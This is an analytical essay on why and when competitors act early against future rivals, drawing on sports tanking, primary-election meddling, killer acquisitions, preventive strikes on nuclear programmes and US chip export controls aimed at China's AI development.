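Attacking the strongest player also takes coordination. When three players remain, the two weaker ones can remove the strongest if both vote against them. If only one does, that player may be eliminated instead, because the strongest player decides ties. Février and Linnemer show that in one equilibrium everyone votes against the strongest player, so nobody wants to look strong, nobody answers correctly and the jackpot stays empty. The same problem arises in the contests where nobody wants an early lead. The show's contestants avoided it by voting against whoever had done badly, which the host's taunts also encouraged.

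Février and Linnemer call the contestants short-sighted because they did not use all the information they had about one another. The show is therefore evidence against the idea that people automatically seek out the most dangerous future opponent. It is weaker evidence about contests in which a strong rival does not benefit the other contestants.

### Choosing an opponent in sport

Athletes do sometimes look further ahead. Many tournaments have a group stage followed by knockout matches, with a fixed rule for who meets whom. Csató (2024), in *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments*, explains how this can reward losing. If two teams advance from each group, the winner of one group usually plays the runner-up of another. A team that already knows a strong team has finished second in the other group may prefer to come second itself and face the weaker team that came first.

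At the 2012 Olympics, officials expelled four women's doubles badminton pairs for trying to lose their group matches to get an easier draw. At a football championship in 1998, Indonesia and Thailand had both qualified for the semi-finals when they met. The winner would have to travel to play the hosts, Vietnam, while the loser could stay where it was and play Singapore. An Indonesian defender deliberately scored an own goal. FIFA fined both teams and banned the defender for life.

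These players did worse on purpose to change their next opponent, so they were thinking ahead, but they did not harm the rival they feared. In the Indonesian case, the players also wanted to avoid the journey.

Such cases are famous partly because they are blatant, and a subtler attempt would be almost impossible to prove. Csató instead estimated how often teams have the opportunity. In simulations of the 2022 football World Cup, the average probability that a group winner could get a weaker opponent by conceding up to five extra goals was about 25%. Changing the schedule and the labelling of the groups would have reduced this probability by no more than three percentage points. The simulations estimate only how often teams could gain by conceding goals, and most teams may well choose not to.

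Looking ahead also helps less when results are hard to predict. Many chess tournaments pair players with similar scores in each round, so a player who loses early faces easier opponents. Cseh, Führlich and Lenzner (2023) simulated such tournaments to see whether losing on purpose could improve a player's final ranking. They gave the player a considerable advantage by assuming that he or she could wait for every other match in the round to finish before deciding whether to lose. Opportunities were common, but a player needed very accurate estimates of future results to recognise them, and even a successful attempt improved the final ranking only slightly. The badminton players, by contrast, had to predict only one match ahead.

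### Choosing an opponent in politics

American primary elections come closer to the elimination model, because a candidate can spend money to help the weaker contender in the other party's primary. Claire McCaskill, a Democratic senator from Missouri, did this in 2012 and later wrote about her reasons. Her campaign spent about $1.7 million on advertisements during the Republican primary that called Todd Akin too conservative, a description likely to appeal to Republican voters. Akin won the nomination, and McCaskill then beat him easily. She had no opponent in her own primary, so no current rival shared the benefit.

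In 2022 Democratic groups used the same method in several states. In one Michigan congressional district, the party's campaign committee spent more than $400,000 on an advertisement that drew attention to John Gibbs's ties to Donald Trump. Gibbs narrowly defeated the sitting Republican congressman, Peter Meijer, then lost the general election to the Democrat, Hillary Scholten. Across the country, six Republicans whom Democrats had helped this way won their primaries, and all six lost in November.

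This record does not show how much difference the money made. Some of these candidates might have won their primaries anyway, and some of the Republicans they defeated might also have lost in November. For example, new district boundaries had made Meijer's seat more favourable to Democrats. The method also failed in some races, such as Colorado's Republican Senate primary, where Democratic groups spent millions of dollars promoting Ron Hanks and he lost.

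The motive in these cases is unusually clear, because a party has hardly any reason to promote an opponent it considers extreme other than to face someone easier to beat. These cases show that experienced organisations will pay to choose a future opponent when the next stage is a few months away and opinion polls indicate who the weaker opponent would be.

### Buying a future competitor

Companies can remove a future rival by buying it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) studied this in the pharmaceutical industry, where researchers can follow individual drug projects from an early stage. A firm that already sells a drug has less to gain from developing a similar one than a newcomer would, because the new drug would take sales from the old one. It may therefore buy the newcomer and close the project.

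"Killer Acquisitions" (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) found that buyers were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it overlapped with their own products. It conservatively estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample served to eliminate a future competitor. These purchases were also disproportionately common just below the size at which firms must notify the competition authorities.

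The effect was strongest where the buyer faced little competition or had a patent with many years left. Such a buyer has more reason to close a rival project because it has a profitable position to protect. The result also fits the free-rider argument, since weak competition means that few other firms share the benefit. Some projects may have been closed for innocent reasons. Most drug candidates fail, and a buyer with experience of similar drugs may be quicker to recognise a bad one. It may also have wanted the newcomer's staff or technology more than the drug. But better judgement about drugs would not obviously make the effect stronger where competition was weak or the patent had long to run.

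Another objection is that banning such deals could reduce the total number of drugs entering development, because the prospect of selling to a large company encourages investors to fund new companies. This matters for policy, but does not count against the claim that some buyers act to prevent future competition.

The owners of a young company also agree to the sale and get paid for it, so a buyer, unlike a saboteur, need not fear their retaliation. By that estimate, more than nine in ten acquisitions have some other explanation, even in an industry where the motive is strong.

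### Sabotage of current rivals

Far more data exist on attacks against people who are already competing. In 2009 a rule change at the Judo World Championships let fighters break an opponent's attack in an unsporting way once without penalty. Data from 1,422 fights show a large increase in such behaviour. Less qualified fighters did it more often, and more qualified fighters were more often the targets. But these fighters were acting against their current opponents, so the data cannot show whether anyone would have acted against a rival they might face in a later round.

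Sabotage also becomes more common when competitors judge one another's work. Dugar and Kamei (2025) found this in a field experiment with vegetable packers in India, who competed for pay under either expert or peer evaluation.

The largest dataset comes from Threadless, an online community whose members submit designs and rate one another's entries. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million ratings by 75,000 people over ten years. Members did not enter every contest, so the researchers could compare how they rated others when they could win and when they could not. Less skilled members tended to promote their own entries. As members became more skilled, they increasingly marked down their closest competitors instead, but were lenient towards people who did not threaten their chances.

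This leniency is a reason for caution about anticipatory sabotage, because skilled members who worried about talented newcomers might have marked them down before they became a threat. But the ratings concern one contest at a time, and a member who is no threat today may never become one, so the ratings do not show whether anyone considered the longer term.

Riedl and colleagues also found that low-skilled members whom others had marked down were less likely to enter future contests, while high-skilled members, who were the more dangerous rivals, were more likely to. Repeated contact also had a mixed effect in a laboratory experiment by Vandegrift and Yavas, where sabotage between regular opponents was rarer but heavier when it occurred.

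## How early have states attacked rivals' nuclear programmes?

Nuclear weapons programmes are the largest set of cases in which states could attack a rival before it had the capability they feared. A programme takes years and needs large plants, and other governments often learn about it long before it produces a bomb. States have attacked some programmes before the first reactor was running and others when there was already enough material for several bombs. In peacetime, though, they have more often considered an attack and decided against it.

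### The record since 1941

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They counted a state as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet member approved one that never took place, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

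States were more likely to attack or consider attacking another country's nuclear programme if they had fought that country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The estimated effect of past fighting was almost three times its standard error, and another team got the same figure when it reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the original data. The rerun confirms the calculation, but not the judgements about which discussions of an attack were serious enough to count.

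Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes more than a dozen attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, all aimed at the nuclear programmes of Germany, Iraq, Iran or Syria. Many are weak evidence of preventive action. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry, and the United States hit an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that only two strikes had taken place in peacetime by then, both by Israel.

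The table shows the main cases in Fuhrmann's survey in which a state considered an attack and did not carry it out.

| State considering an attack | Target | When | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Israel attacked first and won the war |
| Soviet Union | China, which already had the bomb | 1969 | The border crisis eased |
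| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Moscow asked Washington to help, without success |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | India called off an approved raid at the last minute |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | Neither side attacked |
| South Korea, United States | North Korea | 1991–94 | A diplomatic deal ended the crisis for a time |

States often looked for a partner to attack with but seldom found one. In 1977, three years before Iraq invaded Iran, Israel proposed to Iran that they jointly attack Iraq's programme, but Iran was not interested. India hoped Israel would join it in attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant. We would expect partners to be hard to find because of the free-rider problem.

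The evidence on retaliation is less consistent. In their statistical analysis, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred states. But Fuhrmann reports in his survey that the United States decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe, and that Indian officials feared condemnation. The findings may differ because the analysis treats attacking and seriously considering an attack as similar outcomes. Fear of the consequences may stop a government from carrying out an attack without stopping it from planning one.

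### Two unfinished reactors

Osirak was a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before it started running. Iranian jets had bombed it the year before but caused only minor damage.

Israel knew where the reactor was, who was supplying it and roughly when it would start, but it could not know what Iraq would do with it. According to Jeffrey Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, the reactor was subject to international inspection, and France had promised to shut it down if it detected any military use. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, still said that Saddam Hussein would have gone on to build "three, four, five bombs" and that Israel would have been lost.

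Iraqi sources that became available later suggest that the danger was more remote. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, reports that Iraq wanted to gain experience from this reactor, not to make plutonium for weapons in it. Iraq could use that experience if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without inspections.

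Israel timed the attack less by how close Iraq was to a bomb than by how long an attack would remain possible. The Israeli government argued that it had to act before fuel went into the reactor, because bombing it afterwards could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The models of preventive action most favour an early attack when a state expects to lose its chance, as Israel did.

Syria's reactor at al Kibar was also unfinished when Israel bombed it in September 2007. Unlike Iraq, Syria had kept its reactor secret and was building it with help from North Korea. Israel first asked US President George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush later wrote that American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the building housed a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find the other facilities it would need. He refused Israel's request,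 expecting "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning.

Israel thought the same evidence was enough to justify attacking Syria's reactor. The secrecy around the reactor made a peaceful purpose unlikely, but a reactor is only one part of a weapons programme. An Israeli security analyst quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* estimated that Syria would have needed decades of work by thousands of technicians before it could fire a nuclear weapon at Israel. Few governments condemned the raid.

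### Iran, from Stuxnet to the war of 2026

Iran's nuclear programme was more advanced when it was attacked than Iraq's or Syria's had been. By the late 2000s Iran was running thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at the Natanz plant break down. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially acknowledged it.

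The attackers knew a good deal about Natanz, because international inspectors visited the plant and published counts of its centrifuges, but they knew less about what Iran intended. American intelligence agencies had concluded in 2007 that Iran stopped work on weapons design in 2003, but an enrichment plant would let Iran build a bomb sooner if it later decided to.

Outside experts estimated that the Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The operation cost less than an air raid, killed nobody and was hard to trace. A state should need less evidence of danger to justify such an attack, because it loses less if the danger isn't real. But the benefit was also small, and Iran learned that someone was inside its systems.

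By June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90%, and going from 60% to 90% takes much less work than reaching 60%. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had said this amount could in theory be enough for up to ten bombs (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). Building a working weapon would have taken further steps.

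The attackers therefore had a fairly precise estimate of Iran's material but disagreed about its intentions. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. Israel said Iran had recently begun working to turn its uranium into weapons. Israel attacked on 13 June, while Iran and the United States were negotiating, and American forces struck the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later.

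In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than news reports implied, partly because the two countries had never fought a direct war. In 2024 Israel and Iran twice exchanged direct strikes, and the fighting weakened Iran's air defences, which made an attack easier. The 2025 attack went against Fuhrmann and Kreps's forecast, but because it followed these strikes, it is consistent with their finding that states are more likely to attack the nuclear programmes of countries they have already fought.

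On 28 February 2026, during another round of talks, the United States and Israel began a longer war against Iran. They had several aims, and the American government accused Iran of building up its missiles as well as its nuclear programme. A ceasefire lasted from April to July, and then fighting resumed.

The United States did not attack Pickaxe Mountain, a buried site near Natanz, in either war, according to Cook (2026), *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*. President Trump repeatedly threatened to strike it in the autumn of 2026. In late November he said that Iran could still reach a deal, but that Pickaxe Mountain would be a target if the United States attacked again (*Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*, The Jerusalem Post).

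Trump's stated reason was that Iran would use a nuclear weapon if it had one, according to Reuters' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). Begin said something similar about Iraq. In Fearon's model, the attacker fears worse peace terms later rather than an invasion. Leaders may have both fears, and the fear of annihilation is easier to explain to the public, so we can't tell from such statements which fear matters more.

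### Two programmes the United States left alone

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had good reason to expect the Soviet Union to become its main rival. Some Americans argued for using the nuclear monopoly while it lasted. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a truly realistic United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons. If such a country started making them, he thought, a realistic United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat.

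President Truman's government never adopted this policy. An attack would have been difficult because the United States had only about 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and knew little about where the Soviet facilities were. The Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. The government also held back because few Americans wanted to start another war so soon after the last one.

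Waiting for a clear warning would not have worked either. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Bas and Coe's model allows for surprises like this.

China was a much weaker country when the United States considered attacking its nuclear programme, and the United States by then had far more weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that President Kennedy worried that China's type of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. According to Fuhrmann, officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants and even using tactical nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy had an envoy find out whether the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China, would cooperate, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest.

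A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and the test came a month later. The bomb used enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium. They had misjudged which part of the programme was furthest ahead, so an attack based on their analysis might have missed the most important targets.

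The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, an obvious future rival, because doing so was too dangerous. It could have attacked China, but American officials came to believe that they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. They were judging the threat from a small initial arsenal, and could hardly have estimated how powerful China would be sixty years later.

### Did the attacks delay a bomb?

Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied whether attacks work, using 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because they missed or because the attacker did not know where the important facilities were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, some Iraqi facilities survived because the United States did not know about them.

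The attacks that caused a delay came well before any bomb was imminent. Iraq and Syria each depended on a single site and on foreign suppliers. France refused to help Iraq's programme after the Osirak raid. Iran had spread out its facilities and had enough expertise to rebuild them itself. Very early attacks are the most likely to work, but they are also the most likely to be condemned, because they are the hardest to justify under international law when the attacker cannot point to an imminent threat.

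Even a successful early attack can make the target more determined. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the 1981 raid on Osirak led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. In interviews, Iraqi scientists described the effort before the raid as "directionless and disorganized". The raid also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method of making bomb material. The new programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon.

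Other scholars had already doubted the raid's success. In *The Osirak fallacy*, Betts argued that the raid may have sped up Iraq's nuclear programme and that there was no evidence it caused a delay. Dan Reiter reached a similar conclusion, and Arms Control Wonk (2005) checked his work against memoirs and interviews.

Some writers judge the strikes successful by their outcome. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence who flew in the Osirak raid, wrote that Iraq and Syria never fully resumed their programmes. The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, as quoted by the political science blog Duck of Minerva, went further, writing that the raid ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions for good. Iraq's secret programme contradicts Goldberg's claim. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* also calls Yadlin's claim misleading at best,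 because it leaves out what Iraq did after 1981.

A more careful defence of the raid is possible. Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Braut-Hegghammer herself finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder route to one. Iraq might also have started a serious weapons programme even without the raid, given its war with Iran and its interest in learning how to make plutonium. Opinion of the raid became more favourable after the invasion of Kuwait, according to The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*.

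We can't know how Iraq's programme would have developed in the 1980s without the raid, so the size of any delay remains uncertain. But the programme ended only with the Gulf War and the inspections that followed. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might well have had a bomb within a few years. Syria is better evidence that such attacks can succeed, since nobody has found signs that it rebuilt its reactor, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding difficult anyway.

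Braut-Hegghammer suggests in her policy brief that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, especially if suppliers become reluctant. A country further along has the knowledge to rebuild, officials with a stake in continuing, and a new reason to want a deterrent. She warned in 2011 that attacking Iran, which could already enrich uranium but seemed undecided about building a weapon, might lead it to build one sooner.

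By December 2026 events had neither confirmed nor disproved this warning. A leaked American military assessment estimated that the strikes of June 2025 had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while US officials later spoke of about two years. No verified evidence showed that Iran had moved towards building a bomb since the strikes. But inspectors had been unable to enter the bombed sites, and the IAEA reported in September 2026 that it could not establish the size, composition or location of the uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

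Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the UN nuclear agency it could not discuss new inspections while the United States was threatening to attack. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran let the inspectors back in, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). A former adviser to the supreme leader suggested that Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for propulsion systems, although this was not an official decision.

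The strikes clearly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but the attackers also lost much of their knowledge of the programme. Before June 2025, governments disagreed about Iran's intentions but had a good estimate of its nuclear material. Eighteen months later they were uncertain about both. In the models of hidden programmes, states are most likely to attack on suspicion when they face this kind of uncertainty.

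### Timing and the choice of targets

The record does not support a simple rule about when states attack. Bas and Coe's data suggest that attacks are more likely when a programme seems close to success, which they say contradicts earlier studies. Braut-Hegghammer, by contrast, observes in a policy brief that states have attacked enemies suspected of developing a nuclear option rather than those about to acquire a bomb.

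Part of the disagreement may come from different measures of closeness. Bas and Coe used estimates made at the time, and governments can overestimate how close a rival is to a bomb. Attackers have also had reasons for their timing other than a rival's closeness to a bomb. Israel hit two reactors before they could start running, and it attacked Iran after a year in which Iran's defences had weakened.

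None of these attacks was a response only to a country's potential to build nuclear weapons. Even the earliest attack hit a large facility that the attacker had already identified, in a country it regarded as an enemy. Fuhrmann contrasts Iraq with Algeria, which may also have wanted nuclear weapons and was unfriendly to Israel. Israel did not attack Algeria's facilities, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

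States also choose targets they can attack without unacceptable losses. *Unfair fights*, a study of emerging nuclear programmes and preventive conflict, argues that such conflict becomes more likely as the initial gap in power widens, and that a rising state drawing level with its rival is not especially dangerous. The peacetime cases fit this argument. Israel was much stronger than Syria, and it had nuclear weapons when it attacked Iraq. The United States was far stronger than Iran.

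This makes it hard to judge from the record what attacks achieve. All the targets in the table of cancelled attacks either already had nuclear weapons or went on to build them, although South Africa later gave its weapons up. None of the four countries whose programmes were attacked is known to have built one. The bombing does not explain the whole difference. Defeat in war ended the German and Iraqi programmes, and states may have spared some of the countries in the table because their programmes were harder to stop or they had more powerful friends.

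The record is also incomplete. Governments keep failed sabotage and abandoned plans secret, and a country that gives up a programme for fear of attack may never appear in the data. So few countries have attacked in peacetime that one more war can change the apparent pattern, as the attacks on Iran did. The only attacks between countries of roughly similar strength came when they were already at war, as Germany was with the Allies and Iran with Iraq. The United States came closest to attacking a comparably strong rival in peacetime, in the late 1940s, but decided against it.

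## What have states already done to slow rival AI programmes?

The main attempt to slow a rival's AI programme has used trade law, and no state has openly attacked another's AI laboratories. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that train advanced AI and to the machines that make those chips. The United States began these controls while it was ahead, before anyone could know how good Chinese AI would become. The controls have made computing power scarcer in China, but smuggling and rented data centres abroad have made up part of the loss, and China has retaliated.

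### What the United States wanted in 2022

Three weeks before the first rules, President Biden's national security adviser explained the reasoning in a speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He named computing, including chips and AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the next decade. He said the United States had once aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

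The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, said its aim was narrower, to stop China from buying or making certain high-end chips with military uses. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, officials also pointed to China's rapid progress on exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations per second.

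American officials knew that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, because its government had announced this in 2017. They knew much less about what Chinese companies would achieve. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and DeepSeek, which became one of China's best-known AI developers, was not founded until 2023.

The controls therefore restricted DeepSeek before it was founded. This was possible because they apply to an input that every strong AI programme needs. A state that restricts such an input doesn't have to guess which rival will succeed, unlike the attacker in the earlier illustration with four possible rivals, but it does have to be right that the input will matter.

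### How the controls work

Exporters need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security to send the restricted goods to China, and the Bureau has usually presumed that it will refuse one for the most advanced goods. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing speed (trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both thresholds.

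Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections between chips. A year later the Bureau dropped the connection test, so these versions needed licences too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the 2023 changes, which also extended the licence requirements to more countries, as an effort to close loopholes.

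Unlike a ban on selling chips, which affects what China can do this year, the rules on manufacturing affect what it will be able to make for itself several years from now. They cover the tools needed to make advanced chips, and from 12 October 2022 they also required Americans to get permission before helping certain Chinese chip factories, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. In December 2024 the bureau (2024) added more tools and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. It wrote that some of the new rules were meant "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips.

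Most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, so rules that covered only American exports would have achieved little. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022) explains that the United States also claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology. The United States needed help from the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chip-making tools, and both countries adopted restrictions in 2023. They were probably easier to recruit than partners for an air raid on a nuclear programme, because refusing to sell a machine is much less dangerous.

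### Four years of tightening and loosening

The controls have not become steadily stricter. The table lists the main changes up to December 2026.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chip-making tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New thresholds cover chips redesigned for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | More tools, and high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
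| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule" would require licences for chips worldwide | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April–August 2025 | US stops sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, then allows them for a 15% share of revenue | Tighter, then looser |
| May 2025 | US abandons the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| November 2025 | US suspends for a year a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies | Looser |
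| January 2026 | US considers licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences needed for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and for chips sent to five more countries | Tighter |

When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it also acted against Chinese chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that using certain of Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export law. If foreign customers heed this warning, Huawei loses sales that would help it improve.

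The largest loosening came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) after President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers. Buyers must also prevent unauthorised remote use. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Bureau still presumed it would refuse licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China. In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that such companies needed licences wherever they were, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

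A Chinese company could still rent chips in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop this. Sellers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing it have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless they are for American companies.

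Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million on the Bureau's current measure of processing performance. That is about 760 H100 chips, calculated from Nvidia's specifications. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips of similar speed. The rule therefore applies well below the scale of V3's training. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the rule just by spreading the work across several sites.

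The stated aim has also broadened. In 2022 the Bureau wrote mainly about military uses. In 2026 it still cited weapons and cyberattacks, but also wrote that the new restrictions would undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. It exempted systems that recommend products or posts, which it did not consider a comparable threat.

### Are the controls sabotage?

Whether or not they are justified, the chip controls fit the contest definition of sabotage because they deny a rival resources and are costly to the country that imposes them. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 for H20 chips it could no longer sell to China.

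At least part of the purpose of the chip restrictions was to affect who is ahead, not just to keep chips out of weapons. Sullivan's argument was about the size of the American lead, and the 2026 rule covers civilian companies that train advanced models.

They are also anticipatory, because a front-runner acted against a challenger it expected to become stronger, most clearly in 2022. By November 2026 the United States was acting against companies whose models already competed with American models, though they were still behind.

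A government can loosen export controls if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared, so they are easier to justify early than the attacks in the models of preventive action. But a Chinese laboratory cannot recover a year spent without chips, and a Chinese chipmaker that gained customers in that year may keep them.

Domestic politics influenced the timing, as well as estimates of Chinese strength. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) notes that the November rule followed the Republican Party's defeat in the midterm elections, as calls in Washington for tougher measures grew. Nvidia wants to sell chips and many in Congress want to stop it, and policy has shifted as their influence has changed, whereas the models treat a state as a single player with one aim.

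### Did the controls preserve a lead?

The best evidence that the controls hurt is how hard Chinese companies work to get around them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times. Companies that could buy what they needed at home would have little reason to do either. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

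Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, that is about 750,000 to a million chips.

Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figures.

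Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But units shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in these statistics at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026. The totals are rough, because trade records do not show what was inside each server and SemiAnalysis sells data on this market. The evidence of large-scale smuggling is much stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

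China's own production was small by comparison. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. His figure was a forecast, and output has probably grown since, but it suggests that the restrictions on tools and memory had kept domestic chips from filling the gap.

Chinese models nevertheless stayed fairly close. The research group Epoch AI, which compares models by combining their results on many tests, found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. It is unclear how much of that lead came from the controls, because American companies were ahead in 2022 and had more money to spend on computing. Chinese companies could also use chips they had bought before the controls,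 and until late 2023 they could legally buy the versions with slower connections.

### Did they make China more self-reliant?

Critics argue that the controls removed Chinese chipmakers' strongest competitor from their home market, which no subsidy could have done. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang has an interest in ending the controls, but the critics' argument does not depend on his figures. A Chinese company that cannot rely on getting Nvidia chips has more reason to buy from Huawei and adapt its software to Huawei's products, even if they are worse.

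China set up a national investment fund in 2014 to build its own chip industry, so the 2022 controls cannot have created that policy. They may have made private companies more willing to cooperate with it.

China's behaviour after the United States relaxed its rules is some evidence for this argument. According to press reports in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 once it was back on sale, and the internet regulator told the largest companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. Officials also raised fears that American chips might contain hidden tracking or shut-off features. A government that gives up computing power now to build a domestic supply for later must expect the restrictions to return. In contest terms, this is mainly productive effort, because it is meant to strengthen China's own industry, although Nvidia loses sales.

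The two readings are compatible, because the controls could slow Chinese AI for some years and still leave China better able to supply itself afterwards. The raid on Osirak similarly both hindered Iraq's nuclear programme and spurred it on. Whether the United States gains overall depends on when the contest is decided. A stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s matters little if a lead in the next few years settles who wins, but it could matter more than the delay if the contest goes on for decades.

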